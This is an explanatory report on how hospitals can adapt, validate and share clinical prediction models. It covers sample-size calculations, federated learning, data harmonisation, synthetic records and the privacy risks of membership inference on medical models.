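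The sixth main database comes from Salzburg in Austria, where outside data was worth less than at the other five. Salzburg treats adults, so a general adult unit can't assume that the usual range will apply. Londschien and colleagues take the lower value as a sign that Salzburg's patients or practices are unusual. It may also arise partly because they count patients, while a model learns from every hour for which the outcome is known. For circulatory failure, Salzburg supplied about 57 such hours per patient, compared with 10 to 27 in the other main databases. A local model therefore needs fewer Salzburg patients to reach a given accuracy, even if those patients are typical. By the same logic, a model that makes only one prediction per patient would probably need more patients than these figures suggest.

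Some of the upper figures are extrapolations. The Amsterdam database has fewer than 10,000 patients for three of the four prediction tasks, so any crossing point above 10,000 for those tasks at Amsterdam comes from extending the curves beyond the data.

The point where outside data stops helping also depends on how the hospital adapts the model. An adapted tree model keeps its old splits, so a more flexible method might keep the outside data useful as the number of local patients grows.

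### Other evidence on the crossing points

Adapting a model with too little data can make it worse. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) tested a hospital's model on ultrasound images from a $1,350 handheld probe. Fine-tuning on two local images made the model significantly worse, and no training set of up to 27 images made it significantly better than the original. A single calibration constant helped more, cutting the disagreement with sonographers' measurements of the same images from about 8.1 mm to 3.5 mm. It did not improve agreement with the hospital record, which came from other equipment, so the apparent benefit depended on which measurements the researchers treated as correct.

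Studies of quite different models give similar estimates of the value of outside data. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) compared a locally trained model at each of three health systems with a model trained at the other two. The outside model was generally better at the smallest local sample sizes, and local models generally caught up after several thousand examples. In some comparisons, local models needed more data to catch up on AUPRC than on AUROC. Johnson and colleagues concluded in 2018 that a hospital needs a large sample before its own model performs nearly as well as one trained on pooled data from elsewhere.

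Neural networks may keep benefiting from outside data at larger local sample sizes than boosted trees do, because they need more data to train from scratch. On HiRID, Jang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 30% of the stays beat training from scratch on all of them, which gives this some support.

A hospital can also try to forecast how performance will improve with more local data. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) did this for 21 findings on chest X-rays. It fitted a power law, a curve that flattens as data accumulate, to results from fewer than 50 training examples, then used the curve to calculate how many cases each of four models would need to reach an AUROC of 0.90.

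Forecasts of this kind become unreliable far from the data. Suppose a model's error falls by either 13% or 16% each time the sample doubles. With 50 patients, a hospital could hardly tell these rates apart. By 10,000 patients, the error would be 35% of its value at 50 patients under the first rate and 27% under the second. That difference is large enough to move a crossing point by thousands of patients.

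### ICareFM and the value of more outside data

More outside data can replace more local patients, but the number it replaces grows slowly. *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* (Burger, Chopard and colleagues, 2025; full version April 2026) introduced ICareFM, a model pretrained to predict when events in a patient's record would happen. The 2025 model was trained on 650,000 intensive care stays in the US, several European countries and China, with over a billion measurements.

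Londschien and colleagues report that the foundation model ICareFM, tested at a hospital whose data it was not trained on, performed about as well as a model trained on several thousand local patients. They got similar patient numbers for boosted trees, which are far simpler. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, but it provides no evidence that a foundation model makes local data unnecessary.

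Burger and colleagues also found a "square-root" scaling law, in which four times as much outside data gives about the same gain as twice as much local data. As a formula,

value in local patients = k × √(number of outside stays)

where k depends on the hospital and the task. If 650,000 outside stays are worth 5,000 local patients, 2.6 million are worth 10,000. Reaching 50,000 would take 65 million stays, assuming the law still holds at that size. For a hospital in this position, 5,000 more local patients would help about as much as nearly 2 million more outside stays.

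A more recent result suggests that an adapted foundation model can keep outperforming local models up to a larger number of local stays than the boosted trees did. In August 2026, CAIM (2026), a medical AI centre in Vienna, hosted a talk by Moritz Fuchs, one of ICareFM's developers. By then, the team had combined data from the Robert Bosch hospital in Germany with 15 other datasets, totalling over 1.1 million stays. At the Robert Bosch hospital, ICareFM adapted in stages outperformed local models trained on more than 60,000 stays.

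This result suggests that 50,000 patients is not a fixed limit, but it conflicts with the range of 10,000 to 50,000 less than it seems to. The 60,000 local stays represent fewer patients, because some patients return. The large network may also be better than the local models for reasons unrelated to outside data. Training the same network on the local stays alone would separate the effect of the network from the effect of the outside data.

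### How many patients it takes to check a model

The crossing points include only the patients used to build or adapt a model, and testing the model requires more. Londschien and colleagues kept 15% of each database for testing. For kidney injury in eICU, that is about 17,400 patients, far more than most hospitals could spare.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, give formulas for how many patients a hospital needs. The simplest is for the ratio of observed to expected outcomes:

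N = (1 − rate) / (rate × SE²)

The rate is the proportion of patients with the outcome. SE is the standard error that the hospital is willing to accept for the natural logarithm of the ratio. With a rate of 5% and an SE of 0.1,

N = 0.95 / (0.05 × 0.01) = 1,900 patients

If the predictions are right on average, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio will then run from about 0.82 to 1.22. For an average predicted risk of 5%, that corresponds to true rates of 4.1% to 6.1%.

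The formula mostly depends on the number of patients who have the outcome. For outcomes of 5% or rarer, an SE of 0.1 takes a little under 100 of them, so the total number of patients rises steeply as the outcome becomes rarer:

| Outcome rate | Patients for an SE of 0.1 | Of whom have the outcome | Patients for an SE of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 80 | 100 |
| 5% | 1,900 | 95 | 475 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 99 | 2,475 |

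This calculation covers only the average risk. Riley and colleagues give separate calculations for the calibration slope, AUROC and, where doctors will act on a threshold, net benefit, which weighs the good done by correct alerts against the harm from false ones. They advise using the largest of the four sample sizes. For a model that predicts deterioration in COVID-19 patients, 43% of whom deteriorated, the calculations gave 423 patients for the ratio, 347 for AUROC and 949 for the slope. Narrowing the slope's confidence interval from 0.3 to 0.2 would have raised the 949 to 2,137.

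The slope is also likely to need the most patients when 5% of patients have the outcome. For a model with an AUROC of 0.80, Riley and colleagues' formula gives a margin of about ±0.05 around the AUROC with 1,900 patients, which meets their recommended precision. Their formula for the slope gives a confidence interval 0.3 wide with about 3,200 patients. This calculation assumes that predicted log-odds follow a bell curve both in patients with the outcome and in those without it, an assumption they suggest only when nothing better is known.

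Checking a model on a small sample of patients can be badly misleading. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 100 COVID-19 patients for whom the model's predicted risks were exactly right. In some groups, patients with predicted risks below 5% seemed to have a true risk of about 30%.

Even with data from 1,900 patients, a hospital could not tell whether it had passed the point where a local model becomes better. Near that point, the two models' scores differ by much less than the margin of error. Because the difference is so small, choosing the wrong model there would matter little.

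### How many patients it takes to update a model

An update that estimates only one or two numbers can work with fewer patients than a thorough check requires, particularly when the original risks are far off. *MedJev* (2026) tested a model that makes medical predictions without training on the task. For death in hospital, its predicted risks differed from the observed rates by an average of 29 percentage points. Updating the intercept and slope with 50 labelled examples cut this to about 3 points. With 200 examples, the error ranged from 1.4 to 6.4 points across the yes-or-no outcomes.

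This is far fewer than the 500 patients that Ebrahim recommends for the same update, but MedJev had a much larger error to remove than most of Ebrahim's simulated models. The MedJev experiment also shows that an outside model can be hard to replace. Neither of the two types of model trained on local examples reached MedJev's AUROC for death in hospital, even with 1,000 examples.

Larger updates need a different kind of calculation. An old rule of thumb asks for ten patients with the outcome per predictor, and later formulas mostly assume ordinary regression. Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2025), in *A general sample size framework*, instead propose a simulation that works for any method of developing or updating a model. In outline, a hospital would:

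1. List the predictors and assemble a real or synthetic dataset that resembles its patients.
2. Choose a reference model, perhaps a published one, and treat its risks as the true ones.
3. Draw a sample of the planned size and build or update the model on it in the planned way.
4. Apply the result to the whole simulated population and measure how far it falls short of the reference model.
5. Repeat this many times, then try other sample sizes.

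The hospital can set a target for the average result or for the probability of an acceptable result, which Riley and colleagues call assurance. For example, it might want a 90% chance that the calibration slope will be between 0.9 and 1.1. If the slope falls within that range in only 700 of 1,000 simulated runs with 640 patients, the chance is 70%, so the hospital needs more patients or a smaller update. It can also limit the loss of AUROC or the uncertainty in individual patients' risks.

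The simulation's weak point is its reference model. If that model comes from the source hospital and the link between findings and outcome differs at the target hospital, the simulation leaves out the error that the update should correct. An extension allows for uncertainty in the reference model, but someone still has to judge how wrong the model might be. Trying several reference models would at least show how much the answer depends on that choice.

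### A timetable for one hospital

Suppose a hospital has 3,000 admissions a year and 5% of these patients have the outcome, which gives 150 events a year. This is a large hospital by intensive care standards. *Modelling of intensive care unit (ICU) length of stay* covers 125 units, which had a median of 524 patients in 2016 and a maximum of 2,887. The table compares the example hospital with a unit of median size that has the same outcome rate:

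| Goal | Admissions needed | At 3,000 a year | At 524 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate on 500 patients | 500 | 2 months | 11 months |
| Collect 32 events for fine-tuning | 640 | Under 3 months | 15 months |
| Check the average risk (SE of 0.1) | 1,900 | 8 months | 3.6 years |
| Check the calibration slope | 3,200 | 13 months | 6 years |
| Match the unchanged outside model with a local one | 1,500 to 15,000 | 6 months to 5 years | 3 to 29 years |
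| Reach the point where outside data adds nothing | 10,000 to 50,000 | 3 to 17 years | 19 to 95 years |

The figure of 32 events comes from Wang and colleagues' larger fine-tuning test. That many events is enough to attempt an update, but does not guarantee a good one. If the larger hospital adapts the model on its first 640 admissions and checks the average risk on the next 1,900, this takes about ten months in total.

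These times assume that the hospital starts with no usable records. One with ten years of suitable electronic records already has 30,000 admissions and could begin at once. But treatments, equipment and testing habits change, so a model trained on 17 years of patients is partly fitted to outdated practices. Most single intensive care units will therefore have enough patients to adapt an outside model, but never enough recent patients to train a model on their own data alone.

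### Rare outcomes, delayed outcomes and small hospitals

If only 1% of patients have the outcome, the larger hospital sees 30 events a year. Collecting 32 events takes 13 months, and checking average risk takes 9,900 patients, or 3.3 years. Accepting an SE of 0.2 shortens the check of average risk to ten months. The confidence interval for a model that is right on average would then run from about 0.68 to 1.48. That is precise enough to reveal a model that predicts twice as many deaths as occur, but the check could easily miss a 30% error.

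The crossing points are probably also higher for rare outcomes. A local model has to learn what distinguishes patients with the outcome, and 10,000 patients include 500 of them at a 5% rate but only 100 at 1%. Londschien and colleagues' ranges come from fairly common events and from blood levels that every patient in the task has, so they may understate how many local patients are needed for a rarer outcome.

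Delayed outcomes add waiting time, however quickly the hospital admits patients. For death within a year, the larger hospital would admit its 1,900th patient after about eight months but would not know that patient's outcome until month 20. If it adapted the model first, it would finish checking after about 22 months. Some patients will also be lost to follow-up, so if 5% of outcomes are missing, the hospital needs 2,000 patients to end up with 1,900 with known outcomes. Riley and colleagues recommend using simulation to calculate the sample size when follow-up times vary, because simple formulas are hard to derive.

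Checking predictions against an earlier outcome, such as death in hospital, can give a first warning of a problem with the model. But a model could predict deaths in hospital correctly and still be wrong about deaths after discharge, so the early check can't replace the later one.

The smallest of the 125 intensive care units had 152 patients in a year. At a 5% outcome rate, it would see about eight events a year and need more than 12 years to check the average risk with an SE of 0.1. A unit like this can instead turn the formula round and ask how much its existing patients can show:

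SE = √((1 − rate) / (rate × N))

For the unit with 524 patients, one year of data gives an SE of 0.19 and a confidence interval of about 0.69 to 1.45. Riley and colleagues suggest combining data from several hospitals. Four units of median size would together collect 1,900 patients in about 11 months.

However, a combined check can hide errors. If the predicted risks are too high at two units and too low at the other two, the overall ratio may look perfect. The units should also check their separate ratios, even though these are imprecise, and combine data only with hospitals that treat similar patients in similar ways. For a very small unit, it may be more realistic to use a model already checked at a larger, similar hospital, and to change only its intercept if local outcomes clearly show that the predicted risks are wrong.

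## What must hospitals share for each method?

When small units combine their data or borrow a larger hospital's model, something has to leave one hospital and enter another. It can be as much as every patient's record or as little as one outcome rate:

| Method | What crosses the hospital wall | Who needs known outcomes | Must the source hospitals stay involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on local patients only | Nothing | Target | No |
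| Pooled training and domain generalisation | Source patients' records, sent to one place | Sources | No, once training ends |
| Importance weighting, feature alignment, optimal transport | Source or target patients' records, so that one computer holds both | Sources | Yes, unless they hand over their records |
| Correction for a new outcome rate | The finished model, the source's outcome rate and sometimes its alert rates | Sources | No |
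| Test-time adaptation | Finished weights, sometimes with feature summaries such as prototypes | Sources | No |
| New threshold or recalibration | The finished model, or only its predicted risks | Sources, then target | No |
| Fine-tuning, LoRA or a frozen encoder | Finished weights | Target, and sources too unless pretraining used no outcomes | No |
| Federated learning | Model updates in every round | Every participating hospital | Yes, until training ends |
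| Summary statistics for regression | Sums or coefficients, often only once | Every participating hospital | For each exchange |
| Synthetic records | Artificial patients | Sources | No |
| Lessons about model design | A list of network designs and their scores | Sources and target | No |

Recalibration and fine-tuning are the most convenient methods for a small hospital because it receives the model as a file, adjusts it using its own patients' outcomes and sends nothing back. This assumes the model runs inside the hospital. If a supplier runs it on outside servers, the hospital has to send out the patient's input data for every prediction, even if it changes only the decision threshold.

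### How federated learning works

Federated learning trains one model across several hospitals while each keeps its own records, although the updates they exchange can still leak some information about patients. The standard version is federated averaging, or FedAvg. Each round has four steps:

1. A central server sends the current model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients for a short time.
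3. Each hospital sends back the new parameters, but no records.
4. The server averages the parameters and starts the next round with the result.

Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida (2026), in *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm*, give the averaging formula:

new value = sum over hospitals of (n_k / n) × value from hospital k

Here n_k is the number of training patients at hospital k, and n is the total. Suppose hospital A has 3,000 patients and hospital B has 1,000, and one parameter starts the round at 0.50. Training moves it to 0.80 at A and to 0.40 at B. The server calculates

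(3,000/4,000) × 0.80 + (1,000/4,000) × 0.40 = 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70

It does the same for every other parameter, and both hospitals start the next round from the averaged model. A lower value would have fit Hospital B's patients better, but averaging produced a higher one. This is a drawback for a small hospital with unusual patients.

Hospitals usually have to share a little more than the updates. They need common means and standard deviations to scale their inputs the same way, a common value for filling in missing test results, and a way to decide when to stop training. Tertulino and colleagues kept the model from the round with the best AUPRC on held-out patients. In practice, this would require hospitals to combine those patients' scores or histograms of the scores.

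### Why differing hospitals pull the average apart

Averaging finished parameters is not the same as training on pooled records. Suppose two hospitals have 100 patients each and fit a regression with one input, which averages 0 at both. Its variance is 4 at hospital A and 1 at hospital B. The best coefficient is 1 at A and 2 at B. On pooled records it would be

(4 × 1 + 1 × 2) / (4 + 1) = 1.2

The pooled value is closer to A's because the input varies more at A, so A's patients provide more information about the input's effect. But if each hospital trains until its own loss stops falling, A always returns 1 and B always returns 2, and the server averages these to 1.5 in every round. If each hospital instead takes one small step per round, the average settles at 1.2, but the hospitals have to communicate far more often.

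Researchers call this problem client drift. FedProx limits it by penalising the distance between a hospital's parameters and the ones it received. In SCAFFOLD, each hospital corrects every training step by subtracting an estimate of the pull from its own patients and adding an estimate of the average pull across all hospitals. In the example, the two hospitals' pulls cancel at 1.2, so a model that reaches 1.2 stays there.

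Tertulino and colleagues tested these methods on 12 care units of the Boston hospital in MIMIC-IV, treating each unit as a separate hospital. The emergency department had 79% of the stays, and death rates ranged from 0.3% to 20.3% across units. FedAvg peaked after about seven rounds, and by the last of the 50 rounds its AUROC had fallen by 0.084. SCAFFOLD kept improving for much longer and reached an AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.874 for FedAvg's best round. SCAFFOLD needs careful tuning, since its best learning rate differed a hundredfold between the study's two databases.

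FedProx and SCAFFOLD still produce a single model for everyone. Other remedies let part of the model differ between hospitals:

- With local normalisation layers, each hospital keeps its own means, standard deviations and scaling inside the network, and the server averages everything else. This suits hospitals whose monitors or scanners give different readings.
- With personal output layers, the hospitals share the encoder, but each trains its own last layer. The same features can then lead to different risks, which helps if outcome rates or treatment policies differ.
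- With local fine-tuning, the hospitals first train one model together, and each then continues training it on its own patients.

Fine-tuning helped most across care units, where FedAvg had performed poorly. One more pass through each unit's data raised AUROC by 0.010 to 0.024 for six of the seven federated methods and by 0.003 for SCAFFOLD. Across 49 separate hospitals in eICU, fine-tuning raised AUROC by at most 0.002 for any method.

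A personalised method called FedMAP gave more consistent gains in *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026). The study used 54,446 routine blood samples from 25 blood donation centres. FedMAP outperformed a model trained on the centre's own data at 24 of them, and the centres with the weakest local models gained most.

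With personal layers, a hospital that joins later has no output layer of its own and needs patients with known outcomes to train one.

### Exchanging summary statistics once

Regression models often don't need repeated rounds. For a linear regression with one input and no intercept, each hospital can send two sums over its patients, one of input × input and one of input × outcome. In the example above, the sums are 400 and 400 at hospital A and 100 and 200 at hospital B. The pooled coefficient is

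(400 + 200) / (400 + 100) = 1.2

The result is exactly what pooled records would give, and it takes a single exchange. With 14 inputs and an intercept, each hospital sends 135 numbers, whether it has 500 patients or 50,000.

Logistic regression has no equally compact exact summary, because each patient's effect on the fit depends on the coefficients the hospitals are trying to find. The simplest approximation is for each hospital to fit its own model and send its coefficients with their standard errors. Each combined coefficient is the average of the hospitals' values, weighted by 1/SE². If one hospital has a coefficient of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.1, and another has 0.4 with a standard error of 0.2, the weights are 100 and 25, and the combined coefficient is 0.72. This works poorly for small hospitals and rare outcomes, and a hospital with no deaths can't estimate coefficients for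 a model that predicts death.

Another option needs one lead hospital that uses its own records. The others send only the slope of their loss at an agreed starting coefficient, and the lead hospital minimises

its own loss + coefficient × (average slope − its own slope)

SCAFFOLD makes the same correction. In the linear example, if hospital A leads and starts from its own coefficient of 1, the estimate moves to 1.125 after one exchange and to about 1.17 after a second, approaching 1.2. A hospital with no deaths can still contribute, because it can calculate a slope.

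Recalibration can work in a similar way. Tertulino and colleagues point out that a group of hospitals could fit a shared intercept and slope by averaging slopes, without moving any records. A hospital with enough local outcomes would probably do better to fit its own intercept and slope.

A single exchange works less well for neural networks. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* tested networks that learn to predict the next event in a patient's record. When three health systems trained separately and averaged their models' parameters once, the mean AUROC was 0.767. It rose to 0.779 with five rounds and 0.781 with 10 or 50, so a few exchanges were enough.

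### Federated, pooled and local models compared

In most comparisons, a federated model performs nearly as well as a pooled one. Tertulino and colleagues predicted death in hospital using 99,987 stays from the 49 eICU hospitals. FedAvg scored 0.813, FedProx 0.815 and SCAFFOLD 0.819, against 0.818 for pooled training. The largest hospital had 5.5% of the stays, which makes averaging easier than in the care-unit test. The researchers did not compare these models with local-only ones, and they tested only on patients from the same 49 hospitals.

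The study of next-event networks did include local models. It covers 122,251 intensive care admissions at the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and the Boston hospital in MIMIC. The table shows AUROC averaged over 12 outcomes, after one pass through the training data:

| | Chicago | Northwestern | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training patients, approximately | 15,400 | 46,000 | 24,100 |
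| Local model | 0.770 | 0.794 | 0.798 |
| Federated model (FedAvg) | 0.770 | 0.790 | 0.784 |
| Pooled model | **0.790** | **0.802** | **0.808** |

Pooling had a small advantage here, and federated training lost all of it. Training the local networks for five passes, with some changes to the method, raised their average from 0.787 to 0.810, a larger gain than pooling gave. All three health systems also had well over the few thousand patients at which local models catch up, so they had little to gain from a partnership.

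Small hospitals have more to gain from federated learning. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) compared federated and local models for 17,022 patients at 21 Brazilian hospitals. Federated training raised AUROC by an average of 0.060 for a neural network and 0.053 for random forests, but only 0.002 for logistic regression. The significant gains were mostly at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. A neural network trained on a few hundred patients is a weak baseline, so some of these hospitals might have done about as well with a simple local regression.

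Other results are similar but less precise. *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* found that federated models at two centres performed about as well as pooled models and better than local ones. *Development and validation of random-forest based federated ensemble learning algorithms* predicted delirium at eleven Austrian hospitals and found that federated models performed nearly as well as the pooled or local models, with overlapping confidence intervals.

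Few of these studies report how the federated model performs outside the federation, which is what a new hospital needs to know. The study of next-event networks tested models at an outside health system, but it appears to have fitted the final logistic regressions on that system's own outcomes. If so, it tested the federation's encoder at a new site, but not a complete model that a hospital could use without fitting it to local outcomes.

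*Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings* reports that its federated models diagnosed patients at health facilities outside the federation better than a model trained on pooled data. The paper suggests this is because averaging noisy updates stops the network from fitting any one facility too closely. The explanation is plausible, but the result conflicts with the usual view that pooled training sets the upper limit on performance, and other groups would need to replicate it.

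*Multicenter Privacy‐Preserving Federated Models for Predicting Postoperative Delirium and Acute Kidney Injury* also tested its models on a separate external group of patients, after simulating a federation of four centres. The researchers had used the four centres' validation patients to choose the type of network, so they counted only the external group as an independent test.

### Federations between live hospitals

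Most federated studies are simulations, in which one research team holds all the records and divides them by hospital. These simulations test the mathematics but not cooperation between hospitals. *Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (Süwer, Klemm and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 612 studies, of which only 5.2% involved real clinical applications. Of the 68 studies reviewed in *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, six ran between real sites and 12 tested the model on external data.

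EXAM, an early real-world example of federated learning, used vital signs, laboratory results and chest X-rays to predict how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need. According to *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients*, 20 institutes trained it together without exchanging data. Its average AUROC was over 0.92, 16% higher than that of the institutes' local models. This comparison shows the benefit of training on more patients, but not how federated training compares with training on pooled data.

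*Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer* describes how eight German university hospitals trained a network on heart CT scans. They ran 20 rounds, and in each round every hospital made ten passes through its local data. The server was behind a firewall at Heidelberg University, and only the hospitals could open a connection to it. Each hospital needed a username, a password and an approved internet address, and the system encrypted all traffic. The project also had to extract data from each hospital's clinical systems and convert it to a common format.

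Hardware can be another obstacle. *Navigating real-world challenges* describes a pathology project in which each of the three participants had to supply its own graphics processor, and the processors varied greatly in capacity. If the server waits for every hospital before averaging, training can go only as fast as the slowest machine.

Süwer and colleagues are now installing their platform, FL-Net, at ten hospitals in nine countries, with 800,000 patients in total. Their published test simulated clinics of equal size by dividing up one US diabetes dataset. On clinics left out of training, average AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.60 for the federated models and between 0.54 and 0.62 for the pooled models. The software evidently trains models correctly, but dividing one dataset into equal blocks removes most of the differences between hospitals that make real federations difficult.

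### The work before any training

Hospitals can't average their models until the same input means the same thing everywhere. For example, a creatinine result of 1.0 mg/dL is the same as 88.4 µmol/L, so if one hospital forgets to convert its results to mg/dL, patients with healthy kidneys will appear to have severe kidney failure. An analyst would probably notice this in a pooled dataset, but in a federation nobody outside the hospital sees the values, so each hospital has to check its own.

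A common data model gives the hospitals a shared structure and vocabulary. The best known is OMOP (Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership), which covers most kinds of health record. CLIF, the Common Longitudinal ICU Data Format, is a smaller one for intensive care, and the three US health systems above used it. Converting records involves several kinds of work:

- extracting tables from the hospital's own systems and joining them
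- matching local codes for tests, drugs and diagnoses to the shared vocabulary
- converting units, dates and categories
- rejecting impossible values and checking what is missing

Hur, Kwak and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* that converting data to OMOP typically requires clinicians, data managers and database engineers, and can introduce errors or lose information. Conversion therefore mostly takes skilled staff time, which small hospitals lack. The work also recurs because hospitals change their laboratory codes and software.

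FL-Net is designed to spread this work over many studies by letting each hospital save and reuse its conversion rules. Before a project starts, researchers can ask how many suitable patients each hospital has. By default, the hospital's software reports any count below 100 as zero and rounds larger ones up, so 123 becomes 130. Süwer and colleagues expect hospitals to take part only if the benefits exceed the costs, and they recommend paying for local equipment and data preparation.

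A common format does not remove differences in patients and practice. Experts had mapped the three US health systems' records to CLIF, but pooling those records added only 0.013 to the average AUROC after one pass of training.

### Turning records into text

Hur and colleagues tried to avoid hand mapping. Their method writes each event as a short text containing the event type, field names and values. A language network then takes this text as input, so two hospitals can use different codes as long as the descriptions are similar. For Dutch and German records, a language model first translates individual words into English.

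They used seven public datasets from the US, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria to predict death, length of stay, kidney injury and laboratory results. The comparison method used 48 variables that researchers had matched by hand. The table shows average AUROC:

| Method | Trained on one dataset | Trained on all seven |
|---|---|---|
| 48 variables matched by hand | **0.780** | 0.774 |
| Text without translation | 0.776 | 0.784 |
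| Text with translation | 0.776 | **0.788** |

Pooling improved the text method's results and slightly worsened the hand-matched method's. One likely reason is that the text keeps much more of each record than 48 variables can. The text model could also use events from before the patient entered intensive care. The text method's overall advantage over the best hand-matched result was small (0.008). Every test dataset also contributed patients to the pooled training data, so these figures do not show how well the model would perform at a new hospital.

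In a separate transfer test closer to that situation, Hur and colleagues trained a model on one dataset and fine-tuned it with 10% of another's training data. The text and hand-matched methods then performed about equally well, and neither was consistently better across the pairs of datasets. A new hospital could therefore use the text method and skip the mapping without losing accuracy. But 10% meant about 540 stays in the smallest dataset and 7,900 in the largest, so some of these targets had plenty of local data. With all of the target's training data, both methods only returned to about the level of a local model.

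Converting records to text saves mapping work, but it does not reduce what hospitals share. The pooled version needed all the records in one place. The researchers also sent difficult words, with some surrounding text, to GPT-4, a commercial model, to identify which language the words were in. A hospital that did this with private records would send fragments of them outside the hospital. It could instead use a model on its own computers, and the best translations in the study came from a fairly small open model.

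### Passing on lessons about model design

Hospitals can share what they have learned about building models without sharing the models. *Agentic neural architecture search for clinical prediction from electronic health records* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, ATHENA. Four Florida health systems each tried many versions of a transformer network and shared each version's design, size and scores for each outcome, along with facts such as the outcome rate. At the new hospital, language models use this information to propose designs, and the hospital trains and tests these designs on its own patients' data.

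Describing each event with more numbers generally helped with all six prediction tasks. Adding layers to the model generally helped predict death and long stays but not readmission.

Li and colleagues tested ATHENA at a fifth Florida health system and on MIMIC-IV. With equal computing time, it significantly beat all four other search methods in 9 of 12 tests. In predicting death in MIMIC-IV, its AUPRC was 0.798, against 0.788 for the best alternative. ATHENA also saved time because all its candidate designs shared one set of pretrained weights. When the other methods could share weights too, ATHENA still ranked first in 9 of 12 tests, but its lead over the next best was never more than 0.007. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from testing designs faster rather than from the other hospitals' experience.

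ATHENA requires hospitals to share very little, but the new hospital needs a lot of its own data. In MIMIC-IV, ATHENA used 42,494 patients for pretraining, plus 3,642 with known outcomes to train each design for predicting death and 7,284 to choose between the designs. A hospital with that many patients could also fine-tune a borrowed model, but Li and colleagues did not compare ATHENA with that option.

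### Synthetic records

A hospital can also train a generator on its real patient records and share the artificial records the generator produces. Other hospitals can then train any model on these records without further help from the source hospital. The next-event networks described above can serve as generators, because repeatedly sampling the next event produces a complete artificial record.

Synthetic data is usually tested by training one model on synthetic patients and another on the real patients they were generated from, then comparing both models on real patients. When a model is moving between hospitals, those test patients should come from the target hospital. Even a perfect generator would only reproduce the source hospital's patient mix, outcome rate and treatment practices, so a model trained on its output would need the same local correction as one trained on the real records.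 An imperfect generator adds errors, most likely in rare groups and unusual combinations of findings.

Tertulino and colleagues tested SMOTE, a much simpler way to create synthetic patients. It adds patients with a rare outcome by picking points between two real patients who had that outcome. For example, if one patient who died was 60 with a creatinine of 1.0 and another was 80 with a creatinine of 3.0, a point a quarter of the way from the first to the second is a 65-year-old with a creatinine of 1.5. Adding such patients at each eICU hospital lowered the federated models' AUROC by about 0.019. Adding them to the pooled data lowered the pooled model's AUROC from 0.818 to 0.769.

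The loss was larger in the care-unit test, at 0.051 on average. Synthetic patients made up a median of 96% of the deaths in a unit's training data, and Tertulino and colleagues suspect that the networks learned the peculiarities of the few real deaths used to generate them. The synthetic patients were meant to balance the data, not replace it, and a modern generator should produce more realistic ones. But any generator fitted to a handful of deaths has too little information, so synthetic records are least trustworthy for rare outcomes, where small hospitals most need help.

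## Can a shared model reveal the patients it was trained on?

Sharing a model instead of records keeps the records inside the hospital. But hospitals calculate weights, updates and synthetic patients from those records, so all three can carry information about individual people. It can escape in three main ways:

| Route | What the attacker needs | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | The patient's record, or part of it, and the model's predictions | Whether the patient was in the training data |
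| Reconstruction | A hospital's updates and the model they started from | Inputs from patients' records |
| Memorisation | Some facts about the patient, and a model that generates text or records | Other facts from the same record |

Small hospitals and people with rare diseases are the most exposed to all three, because a single patient has more influence on the model. Each patient supplies 0.5% of the average loss in a training set of 200, but only 0.0005% in a set of 200,000. An unusual patient has extra influence because few similar patients contribute to the same prediction.

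### Finding out who was in the training data

A model usually gives a slightly higher probability to the right answer for patients it was trained on. An attacker can enter a patient's record and compare the prediction with those of similar models trained on other people.

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured how well this works for each patient separately. For each of seven clinical datasets, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients. They then compared the models that had seen a given record with those that had not, using the log-odds of the probability given to the right answer. The attack's AUROC for that record is

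Φ((mean with the record − mean without it) / √(variance with + variance without))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 in both groups of models. If the means are 2.0 and 1.9, the AUROC is 0.56, little better than guessing. If they are 2.0 and 0.5, it is 0.98.

In every dataset, the attack was close to guessing when averaged over all records, but it worked very well for a few patients, sometimes almost perfectly. Larger models exposed more patients. In a collection of skin images, the share of patients with an attack AUROC of at least 0.95 rose from zero for a small network to about one in 10 for a large one.

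The most exposed 1% of records came disproportionately from small groups. In emergency department records, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common in that 1% as in the whole dataset. Among mammograms, those with suspicious findings were almost 13 times as common in the most exposed 1%.

An attack on a real model can take few resources. Knolle and colleagues attacked two public chest X-ray models using only one other public model for comparison, and the attacks had AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The patients in the training data came from one hospital and the comparison patients from another, so the attacks may have worked partly by detecting the hospital. The same problem affects *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026), which found the most leakage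 in small or single-institution groups.

Results for a foundation model trained on health records were more reassuring. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference between the scores of training patients and other patients. But this result was an average, which can hide a few very exposed patients.

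The harm depends on what being in the training data reveals about a patient. The attacker already has at least part of the record, and learning that someone once visited a large general hospital may not matter much. But if a hospital has fine-tuned the model only on patients with HIV, membership reveals the diagnosis. Releasing several models trained on the same patients increases the risk. In *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability* (2026), an attack on a single skin-image model had an AUROC of only 0.521, but an attack that combined that model with others trained on the same patients did substantially better.

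### Rebuilding records from updates

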